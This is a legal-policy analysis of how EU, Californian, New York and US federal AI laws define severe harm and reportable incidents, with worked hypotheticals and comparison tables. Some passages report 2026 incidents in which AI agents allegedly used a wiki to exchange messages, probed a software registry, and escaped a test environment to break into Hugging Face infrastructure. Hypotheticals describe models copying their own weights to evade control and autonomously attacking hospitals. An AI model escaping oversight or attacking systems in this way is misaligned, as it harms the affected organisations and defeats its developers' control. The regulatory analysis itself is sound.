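Several researchers have proposed measures that go beyond casualties and dollars without falling back on a general phrase. The most developed example comes from European financial regulation. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other financial firms judge the seriousness of a computer failure by several measures, which Gomez and colleagues list:

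- more than 10 percent of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two member states;
- a financial impact of more than 100,000 euros.

A threshold based on the number of people affected would cover a data breach that harms many people slightly, but on its own it would cover too much. OpenAI's figures imply that ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users, so a trivial fault could affect 100,000 people, roughly one in 7,000 users, within minutes. Also requiring a minimum duration or degree of harm would help.

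A threshold based on hours of lost service would suit power cuts and network failures, which can do great harm without destroying property. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* already grades incidents this way, from brief interruptions through regional outages to system failures. In some fields, accident law multiplies the length of an outage by the number of people affected, so a long outage in a small town can count as much as a short one in a city.

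Gomez and colleagues would also group incidents that share a cause, as European financial rules do. The cause might be a technical fault, a capability of the model, or the setting in which people use it. Grouping is meant to cover harms that the single-incident rule excludes. In their test, both the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots warranted escalation once they grouped the cases. But the result depended on judgment, because neither case reached the "severe" level in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both had moderate scores in several categories, and the scale included no method for adding these up. The test also covered only ten incidents, and the same researchers designed and applied the criteria.

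Irreversibility comes closest to identifying the worst harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. Gomez and colleagues assess it in four steps: whether anyone can contain the event, restore control, repair the technical systems, and return society to its earlier condition. The overthrow of a constitution would fail the last step even if nobody died. But SB 53 requires companies to assess risks in advance, and predicting whether a country will recover its democracy is much harder than seeing that a hospital can restore its files. Many trivial things are also irreversible, so a law would need to combine irreversibility with some measure of importance.

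Two other methods are meant to put different harms on one scale. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has six levels, each of which matches a number of deaths with equivalent financial losses, job losses, environmental damage and social disruption. The social disruption ranges from large protests to the collapse of civilisation. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks harms to individuals, organisations, society and the environment by severity, so an assessor only has to judge which of two harms is worse, not by how much. It is easier to agree on a ranking than on how many lost jobs are equivalent to a death, but a legislature would still have to decide where in the ranking a catastrophe begins.

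Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for changes in harms that have no beginning or end. Banks expect some fraud every year and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could likewise agree on categories of psychological harm, measure them continuously, and report a sudden or sustained rise. At present each company uses its own categories and publishes occasional snapshots, so nobody can combine the figures. The method would also miss a harm that was already common when monitoring began, because it would look normal.

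Kulveit and colleagues propose similar monitoring of people's influence over society. They would track the share of the economy that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that people still create, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether citizens can understand them. They leave the question of which values would be dangerous to future research. A government could collect most of these figures from companies and official statistics, but a developer could not use them to decide whether its next model poses a catastrophic risk.

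## The case for defining severe harm in words

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates the most capable AI models, defines severe harm in words, without a casualty or dollar figure. Laws and official guidance in several other places do the same. Such definitions can cover violated rights and failing public services, which a count of casualties and property damage mostly misses, but they leave companies less sure of what the law expects. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on these models only since August 2026, so there is only a little evidence of how the definitions work in practice.

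### Systemic risks and serious incidents

The AI Act uses two terms for severe harm. A *systemic risk* is a danger that a developer must assess and reduce in advance, much like a catastrophic risk in SB 53. A *serious incident* is something that has already gone wrong and that the developer must report. One death is enough for a serious incident, but comparing that with California's figure of 50, which applies to catastrophic risk, makes the two systems seem further apart than they are.

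Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three elements. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The Act sets no numerical threshold for the harm, although it identifies the models by presuming systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure.

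Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "serious". The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers "high-risk" systems such as hiring software and expressly excludes general-purpose models. But the same definition applies to both, so companies such as OpenAI have little better guidance.

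The draft is fairly concrete about health, treating an injury as serious if, for example, it threatens life, impairs a part of the body or puts someone in hospital. SB 53 has no such explanation of "serious injury". For property, the main test is whether the owner can still use it for its purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. That minimum rises with the price, so a wrecked delivery van could qualify while a dented airliner might not. Officials should also consider the property's cultural importance and the effect of its loss on people's livelihoods.

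Guidance can greatly change a definition, as the Act's clause on fundamental rights shows. The clause omits the word "serious", so read literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection by a hiring system reportable. The draft guidance counts only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The draft does not specify how many candidates make a large scale.

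### The Code of Practice

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Companies that sign that part must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

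The last of these has no equivalent among SB 53's harm pathways. It would cover a model that made election propaganda far more persuasive, even if nobody was hurt. The cyberattack category is also broader than SB 53's, because it covers models that help people carry out attacks, whereas SB 53 requires a model to act without meaningful supervision.

Signatories must draw on a much longer list of examples when they look for other systemic risks. The list includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power, loss of privacy and harm to public mental health, most of which SB 53 does not cover. But a company only has to consider these examples, and it may conclude that any of them is not a systemic risk of its model. That conclusion would often be easy to defend for slow changes in society.

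The Code also leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. The company must define levels of risk, justify them and say what safeguards each level requires. The Code has no minimum comparable to California's figure of 50. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must enforce definitions that companies partly set for themselves and that outsiders cannot easily compare.

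The Code is more exact about serious incidents. A company must send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

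### What applies at the end of 2026

The EU has postponed part of the AI Act, but not the rules for the most capable models. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026.

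The main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The separate duty to report serious incidents involving these systems, in Article 73, was not postponed. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were, so the duty probably doesn't apply to any system yet.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes a heavier burden than expected to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. This problem concerned the requirements for high-risk systems in general, not the definition of harm. Still, it shows a practical drawback of broad legal language, which is that companies often need a second set of documents before they can apply it, and those documents can be late.

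### The drafters' reasons

The European Commission wants reports to work as an early warning. If an AI system misreads a scan and a patient dies, other hospitals may be using the same system. If the rule required a report only after 50 casualties, the report would arrive after the error had spread. Under the draft guidance, reports are also meant to make companies answerable for their products and let authorities act quickly. Reports can serve these purposes without a disaster, so the threshold can be as low as one death.

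The Commission sees a danger in setting the threshold too low, because authorities could be overwhelmed by incidents that need no action from them. The word "serious" is meant to filter out those incidents.

The Code's drafters preferred words for a different reason, the speed of AI development. They asked readers to interpret the Code according to its purpose so that it stays useful as models change. For risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data, they also invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a danger. A casualty figure is hard to apply to such risks. A developer that cannot estimate whether a new kind of failure would injure five people or 500 may still be able to tell that it would be hard to reverse or could set off other failures. The Code treats both as signs of systemic risk.

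The Code can also adjust a company's duties to the size of the danger, requiring closer assessment of larger risks and more detailed reports of worse incidents. This avoids much of the cliff effect in a law that treats 50 casualties differently from 51. A company must still draw a line, however, when it decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### The OECD, South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

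The European wording closely follows work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes an AI *incident*, which causes harm, from an AI *hazard*, which could cause it. A *serious* incident causes a death or another harm of roughly the kinds in the EU's list, though the OECD also includes harm to communities and serious breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

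It defines an AI *disaster*, its closest term to a catastrophe, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. This definition takes account of the victims' circumstances, which a fixed figure cannot do. Sixty serious injuries could overwhelm the only hospital on a small island, while the hospitals of a large city might treat the same number in an evening. The disadvantage is that a company assessing its model in advance does not know which community an accident will strike, or how well prepared that community will be.

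South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including energy, health care and hiring. Developers of models above a computing threshold must also identify and reduce risks and prepare to respond to safety incidents. As in Europe, the law sets a numerical threshold for computing power but not for harm.

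China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. It grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It also mentions loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Its lack of casualty figures is a choice, since Chinese rules on work accidents and cybersecurity incidents have numeric tiers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

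The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators and voluntary promises. The Code's chairs, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with it, praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring experts even though it had no regulation to enforce. At a 2024 summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks" would be intolerable. Each company could decide what "severe" meant, which helps explain why OpenAI's preparedness framework sets its threshold at thousands of casualties while xAI once used 100 deaths.

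### A two-day power failure under both definitions

Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model cuts off electricity to a region for two days. Three people die, including one whose breathing machine stops, and losses total $400 million.

The European definition first requires showing that the AI system caused the harm, directly or indirectly. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, it is enough that the three people would probably have lived if the agent had worked properly, even if the agent never touched the breathing machine. A user's wholly unexpected misuse of the agent might break this causal link, but an ordinary malfunction would not.

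One death is enough to make an event a serious incident, and a developer that follows the Code has ten days to report it.

The power failure is a harder case. Losing electricity across a region is surely a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but the disruption must also be irreversible, and power returned after two days. Under the draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys records beyond recovery or disables a substation that takes years to replace. An outage that leaves the grid intact would probably fail this test. A developer might not know on the first day whether the grid is intact, and under the draft, providers of high-risk systems who are unsure should send an initial report within two days.

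The 400 million dollars matters only if it includes serious harm to property. Ruined factory equipment could qualify, but sales that shops lost while closed probably could not. No obvious breach of fundamental rights occurred. If the agent brought down the grid by hacking into it, the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would also apply.

The event is quicker to assess under California's severity threshold. Three deaths are far below the casualty figure, which the event would reach only if at least 48 other people were seriously injured. The full 400 million dollars is below the dollar figure, even if all of it is property damage. The two amounts cannot be combined, so the event falls below the threshold whether or not it involved a listed pathway.

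California's SB 53 might still require a report of the three deaths. It requires developers to report when they lose control of a frontier model and this causes a death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The deaths would be reportable if the agent escaped its developer's control, but probably not if a grid operator's scheduling tool made a mistake.

Small changes to the facts alter the results:

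| Version of the power failure | Serious incident in the EU? | Above California's severity threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Three deaths and $400 million of loss | Yes, because of the deaths | No |
| Nobody hurt, grid intact, losses only from closed businesses | Probably not | No |
| Nobody hurt, but a lost substation will take years to replace | Yes | Only if property damage exceeds $1 billion |
| Sixty serious injuries and little damage | Yes | Yes |
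| Three deaths and $1.2 billion of property damage | Yes | Yes |

The second row weakens the argument that the European approach covers infrastructure harm in words where counts would miss it. Two days without power could disrupt millions of lives, yet if everyone stays safe, the Act may not require a report. The problem is the word "irreversible", not the use of words in general. Even so, a numeric rule based on how many people lose power and for how long would cover this case more reliably.

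The two systems also differ in what a developer must assess before an incident. The Code requires a company looking for systemic risks to consider risks to critical infrastructure, while under SB 53 the company could leave a failure of this size out of its assessment unless it saw a foreseeable and material risk of a much worse one.

### Evidence from the first incidents

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how companies and regulators read the European terms. In May, thousands of the agents allegedly took over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. In the same month, according to independent security researchers, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI has said that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. In July, models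 escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office.

Commentators disagree about whether the Act required the Hugging Face report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition arguably does not cover the break-in, because it led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting them, but neither the Commission's statement nor the Code is binding, and the Act's own list does not mention such breaches.

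News reports seem to disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

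*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) assumes that the report concerned the wiki and finds it hard to fit the event into the definition. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event either. The closest term is a *near miss*, which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Companies must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but they do not have to report each one.

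A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it had reported the incident that looked worst.

These cases show real uncertainty, but all three involve OpenAI, so they can't show how often companies disagree about the terms. OpenAI's decisions might even be consistent with each other, since it reported the confirmed break-in and filed nothing on an attempt it could not confirm. A fair comparison would need similar incidents at several companies. That may become possible, because the Commission has also questioned Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

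Lawyers had expected the definition to cause trouble. DLA Piper (2025) described many of its terms as undefined or vague, and reported broad criticism from industry. Latham & Watkins noted that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives developers some leeway. A developer can use that leeway to stay silent or to report when in doubt. The Code encourages reporting by recognising that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", a line that Hennis thinks matters to companies facing an ambiguous event.

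### When vagueness is worth its cost

All three cases would clearly have fallen below California's thresholds, because nothing suggests that any of them came near 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It was unclear whether they met the European definition, and in at least one case that uncertainty led to a report. The AI Office then judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A regulator that wants to learn about new kinds of failure gains more from a definition that might cover them than from one that clearly excludes them.

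The case for defining severe harm in words applies mainly where a mistake has minor consequences. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and perhaps causes the company some embarrassment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a first report may leave gaps, as long as the company records what it does not yet know. An order to withdraw a model is much more expensive, and a company could fairly ask for a clearer threshold before it faced such an order.

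European penalties, however, can be large. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently breaking these rules. For a company with 50 billion dollars of turnover, the maximum is 1.5 billion dollars, compared with one million dollars per violation in California. Fair notice matters more when the penalty is larger, so the European terms need more explanation than California's. At present, the most detailed guidance is a draft written for other kinds of AI.

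The AI Office could find out how much more explanation companies need by sending the same ten incident descriptions to every company that has signed the Code and asking which ones they would report, and how soon. If the answers differed widely, it could add worked examples to its guidance, or figures like those that EU law already gives banks for judging computer failures.

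## What counts towards the figures

The European definition takes judgment to apply because its terms are broad. The American definitions use figures, but applying them also takes judgment, because someone must first decide which injuries, losses and events count towards the total. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois definitions "virtually identical", so a doubt about California's wording usually applies to the other two.

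### Forecasts and counts

The same figures apply before and after an event. Beforehand, a developer estimates whether its model could contribute to more than 50 casualties. Afterwards, the developer or the state has to count the casualties.

An attack can count even if its average outcome is below the threshold. Suppose a developer thinks a certain chemical attack would injure ten people nine times out of ten and 200 people the tenth time. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 injuries. But SB 53 refers to a risk that the model "will materially contribute" to more than 50 casualties, so the developer has to consider the one-in-ten chance of 200. It can leave the attack out only if the chance of that outcome, including the chance that anyone attempts the attack, is too small to be foreseeable and material.

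The definition treats 51 casualties and five million alike. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 22, 2026, uses the same figures. But it would also judge a developer's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The number of casualties above the threshold would therefore still matter.

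The wording is less clear about harm that has already happened. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a developer warns of a nerve gas attack with 200 casualties, and such an attack then injures 12 people. The catastrophic risk never materialised on a narrow reading, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties, but on a broad reading it did, with less harm than the developer feared. The narrow reading fits the definition better, though the instruction to construe the act liberally gives the broad one some support.

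A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, so after an unforeseen event with 80 casualties, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had existed. Read literally, the foreseeability requirement would exempt the events that a state most needs to hear about. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the details were not, as courts often do in negligence cases.

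### Counting people

Deaths and serious injuries go into one total. If a chemical attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 21, the total is 51, one more than the threshold of 50. Under the definition, each person counts once, so if one of the injured dies a week later, the total is still 51.

The total depends on all 21 injuries being serious. If doctors decide that one is minor, the attack has exactly 50 casualties and falls short. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and other statutes offer several models:

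- California's battery law uses "serious bodily injury", which includes a concussion or a broken bone.
- California's workplace safety law generally requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests, an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement.
- New York's car insurance law counts any fracture, and also some injuries that prevent most normal activities for at least 90 of the first 180 days.

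Someone who breaks a wrist and goes home the same evening counts as seriously injured under the battery and car insurance laws, but not under the workplace law. A court could adopt any of these tests or write its own.

It is also unclear whether psychological injury counts. SB 53 uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" in its reporting rules but only "serious injury" in the casualty figure. A lawyer could argue that the legislature left out "bodily" on purpose and that lasting psychiatric harm therefore counts, but the difference may just be loose drafting. Including psychiatric harm could make a large difference to the count, because an attack on a crowded station can traumatise many more people than it wounds.

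The act also sets no time limit for deaths. This rarely matters, because most people who die later are seriously injured from the start and already count. Radiation is an exception. If a radiological weapon gave each of 100,000 people an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, a developer would forecast 100 deaths, twice the casualty figure. But the official count might never pass 50, because doctors usually cannot tell which cancers the radiation caused.

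California's homicide law presumes that a killing was not criminal if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the injury, though prosecutors can rebut the presumption. A court might borrow that period when applying SB 53, although SB 53 does not require it to.

The definition also does not limit who the victims are or where they live. People in other states and countries count, and an attacker who dies from his own weapon apparently would too.

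### Counting money

A fall in share prices does not count towards the dollar figure in California. If a cyberattack wipes $5 billion off a listed company's market value, none of that loss counts under the equity exclusion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same exclusion. Any property damage that causes the fall still counts, so the attack would pass the threshold if it also destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment and data.

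The exclusion covers only equity. A company's bonds may also lose value after an attack, but bonds are debt, so the exclusion does not apply to them. Even so, the lost value might not count as damage to property.

The equity exclusion may suggest that "damage to, or loss of, property" covers more than things that someone has destroyed or taken. A shareholder whose shares fall by half still owns the same number of shares, so under the narrower reading the fall would never have counted and the legislature would not have needed to exclude it. A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that other losses of value count. A developer's lawyer could answer that the exclusion was only a reassurance. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives this answer some support, because it lists the exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents'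 concerns.

A ransom is the easiest of the disputed losses to include. Money is property, so a hospital that pays a ransom has lost property. The law's list of harm pathways also includes extortion, which usually means using threats to obtain property, and it would be odd to list that crime but not count the money taken.

Some recovery costs are more likely than others to count as property damage. The cost of repairing a damaged machine is a normal measure of the damage. But a court might decide that paying consultants, notifying patients and buying better security are expenses that follow from the attack, not damage to property.

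Lost revenue is the least likely loss to count, because income that a business merely expected is not usually its property. The first RAISE Act would have made it easier to include. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the version Hochul signed in December 2025 covered "damages to rights in money or property". A clinic's right to payment under an existing contract is a right in money, and "damages" is the legal term for compensation, which can include lost profits.

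California and New York dropped that phrase, which suggests a narrower meaning. But the Assembly committee's September analysis still used it in one passage after it had been removed from the bill. The committee may have seen no important difference, or its staff may have copied an old paragraph. A business could also argue that lost customers are damage to its goodwill, which California law treats as property.

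These choices can decide whether an attack meets the threshold. Suppose one attack causes the following losses:

| Loss | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment and data | $450 million | $450 million |
| Ransom | $100 million | $550 million |
| Consultants, notices and other response costs | $300 million | $850 million |
| Lost revenue | $400 million | $1.25 billion |

The attack's total passes one billion dollars only if it includes lost revenue and at least some of the ransom or response costs.

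Read literally, the definition could cover a loss of the developer's own property, even if nobody else was harmed. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a trade secret and can be extremely valuable. If a model evaded its developer's control by copying its weights to a public website, the developer might lose more than a billion dollars of intangible property. The legislature probably did not intend the definition to cover this, since the act's separate reporting rule for stolen weights requires a developer to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

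The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, left it unclear whether a fall in share prices would count towards the dollar threshold. It defined property as including "tangible or intangible property", and its definitions did not exclude equity. The FRONTIER Act restored the exclusion seven weeks later.

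### One incident or forty

Suppose a frontier model, acting without human supervision, attacks 40 hospitals and does $30 million of property damage at each, for a total of $1.2 billion. The attack passes the $1 billion figure if it is a single incident, but if each hospital is a separate incident, none of them counts, because each reaches only 3 percent of the figure.

SB 53 does not define "incident", so whether an AI model's attack on 40 hospitals counts as one incident or 40 probably depends on how the attack works. Most people would call it one incident if the model releases a single self-spreading program that infects all the hospitals, or corrupts one software update that they all install. If the model breaks into one hospital after another for a month and changes its methods each time, there are probably 40 incidents. The legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the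 bill in September 2025, which makes it hard to argue that a common plan is enough to make them one incident.

Many attacks would fall between these examples. Copies of one model might break into all 40 hospitals separately, but on the same night and through the same flaw. A court could emphasise the shared time and cause, or the separate break-ins, and the act does not favour either.

A better argument for combining the losses comes from the rest of the sentence. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and one of those things is evading control. If a model escapes from its developer and then attacks 40 hospitals over a year, the escape could be the single incident, and all $1.2 billion of damage would arise from it. If a model helps a group make a nerve agent and the group uses the agent in five attacks, the help could be the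 incident. This reading fits the words, but it would weaken the single-incident rule considerably, and a court might prefer the everyday meaning of "incident" as the event that hurts people.

Legislators have dealt with separate events in several ways:

| Text | How separate events add up |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, as introduced | Related cyberattacks count together |
| SB 1047, final text | A "series of cyberattacks" counts together |
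| First RAISE Act | No single-incident rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | One incident only |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No single-incident rule |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | One incident only |

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the first version of SB 1047, referred to "a single incident or multiple related incidents". Under that wording, a court in the hospital case would only have had to decide whether the break-ins were related, not what counts as an incident. The same model attacking the same kind of target is good evidence that they were related.

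The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June 2026 federal draft dropped the words "single incident". The draft counted harm "as a result of" a frontier model doing any of the listed things and set no time limit, so the figures could have worked as a running total for each model. Such a total would include a fraud that took a little from each of millions of people, which the state laws probably miss. It could also count 51 unconnected assaults over several years as a catastrophe.

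The FRONTIER Act returned to "a single incident". If Congress wants to cover linked attacks without adding up unrelated ones, SB 1047's original phrase is a better model than either federal text.

### Material contribution

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute" either. California courts may look to their test for negligence, which requires a cause to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

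If a model corrects a mistake that would have left a chemist's nerve agent harmless, it has clearly made a material contribution. If it only tidies up the chemist's shopping list, its contribution is trivial. If the chemist would have found the mistake alone two weeks later, it is uncertain whether the contribution is material, because the model sped up the attack but the same people would probably have died without it.

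The June federal draft might have been stricter about causation, even though it was looser about incidents, because it required the harm to be "a result of" the model's conduct. In that last case, a developer could argue that deaths that would have happened anyway were not a result of its model. The FRONTIER Act went back to material contribution.

Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act as introduced in 2025, harm that a person inflicted with a model's help was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Giving a beginner a working method would surely meet this test, but saving an expert two weeks might not.

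The amended RAISE Act lets a large frontier developer argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. That argument alone should not take an event outside the definition, because several causes can each contribute materially to the same harm. If a model teaches a terrorist how to carry out an attack, the terrorist is responsible for the attack, but the model has still contributed to it.

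### Information available elsewhere

SB 53 excludes public information, such as a recipe on an ordinary website, because a model that repeats it adds little danger. The legislature followed the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technology already created.

It is harder to tell whether the exclusion applies when a model combines public facts from 50 obscure papers into a set of instructions that is not itself public. The Assembly committee's analysis suggests that the exclusion should not apply, because it contrasts a search engine that finds facts about pathogens with a model that "can synthesize that information" and guide someone through making a pathogen. The exclusion also requires the public version to be in "a substantially similar form", which supports the same conclusion.

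SB 1047's final text, in AGORA, excluded information only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably get it from sources other than a covered model. A thesis that only a virologist would know how to find might fail that test but pass SB 53's, so SB 53 may exclude more technical knowledge.

In the weapons pathway, the two federal texts also replaced "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". If one company releases a model that anyone can download and that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, a rival could argue that such help is now publicly available, so its own model no longer meets the test. SB 53 blocks this argument because its exclusion does not cover information that comes only from foundation models. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, but the new wording of its pathway might still allow the argument.

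The exclusion in SB 53 also covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out a cyberattack itself, even if every technique it uses appears in a public manual.

### Attacks that people direct

Criminals might instead use the model to attack the same 40 hospitals, choosing each target, reading the model's reports and approving each step. Even if the attack caused $1.2 billion in damage in one incident, SB 53's cyberattack pathway would not cover it, because the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Constant direction by a criminal is human oversight in the ordinary sense, and the phrase does not require the human to be trying to keep the model safe.

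The text is less clear when the criminals are less involved. If they only type one instruction to attack hospitals, a person has chosen the goal but nobody supervises the model's conduct. That probably meets the condition, since the phrase refers to how the model acts and not to who started it. If someone watches the model work but never intervenes, the result may depend on whether that person understood what it was doing and could have stopped it. Agents that work alone for hours make such cases more likely.

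A court would probably not apply the third pathway, evading the control of the "developer or user", when criminals have tricked a model into ignoring its safety rules. A prosecutor might argue for it because the model is doing things its developer tried to prevent. But the model is still following its user's instructions, and the criminals did the evading. If every such trick met the third pathway, the oversight condition in the second would rarely matter, because most criminal use of a model breaks its developer's rules.

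The Assembly committee explained the pathways as capabilities that had previously required expert knowledge, and mentioned models that can write malicious code and find weaknesses on their own. The pathway does not cover a model that writes code for a human attacker, although the committee's reasoning applies to that case too. SB 1047 covered such help through its clause on "precise instructions", but only for attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 does not have that limit.

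The FRONTIER Act may still count attacks directed by humans. It adds a "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model might help with, and it sets no oversight condition for harm involving such help. The bill's definitions do not include "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether ordinary ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) would qualify.

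The table compares the four cases under each text, on the assumption that the chemical attack involved expert help that nobody could get elsewhere and that all the hospital losses are property damage.

| Case | SB 53 and the other state laws | SB 1047, final text | First RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack, 30 dead and 21 seriously injured | Yes | Only if 51 is "mass casualties" | No, below 100 | Yes | Yes |
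| Autonomous attack costing 40 hospitals $30 million each | Only if one incident | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only if one incident |
| Cyberattack that causes a $5 billion fall in share prices and no other loss | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| The hospital attack under close human direction | No | Yes, if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions | Probably not | No | Only if it involves a "cyber weapon" and is one incident |

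### Who can settle the open questions

New York is the most likely place for an early answer on what counts towards the figures. Its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this power as broad. When Hochul signed the original act, she complained that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act still does not define "serious injury" or "incident". The department could specify that a broken bone is a serious injury, or that attacks through the same flaw on the same day are one incident. It could not lower the casualty figure to 40 or remove the oversight condition, because a regulation cannot contradict the statute.

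California gives no agency a similar power over the definition. Its Office of Emergency Services can decide which federal reporting rules are good enough to replace the state's, but it cannot define "serious injury". Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties, and a dispute over the figures might not arise until a company has failed to report a disaster.

Under SB 53, a safety worker who suffers retaliation for warning of a catastrophic risk can sue the developer before any catastrophe happens. If the warning was about linked attacks on hospitals, the judge might have to decide whether the attacks could count as a single incident. The first ruling on what counts as a single incident could therefore come from an employment case.

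Before any of these decisions are made, a developer can state in its framework that it treats linked attacks as one incident and includes recovery costs in its estimates. This would take little extra work when the duty is to assess and disclose, and it would let outsiders compare companies' assessments.

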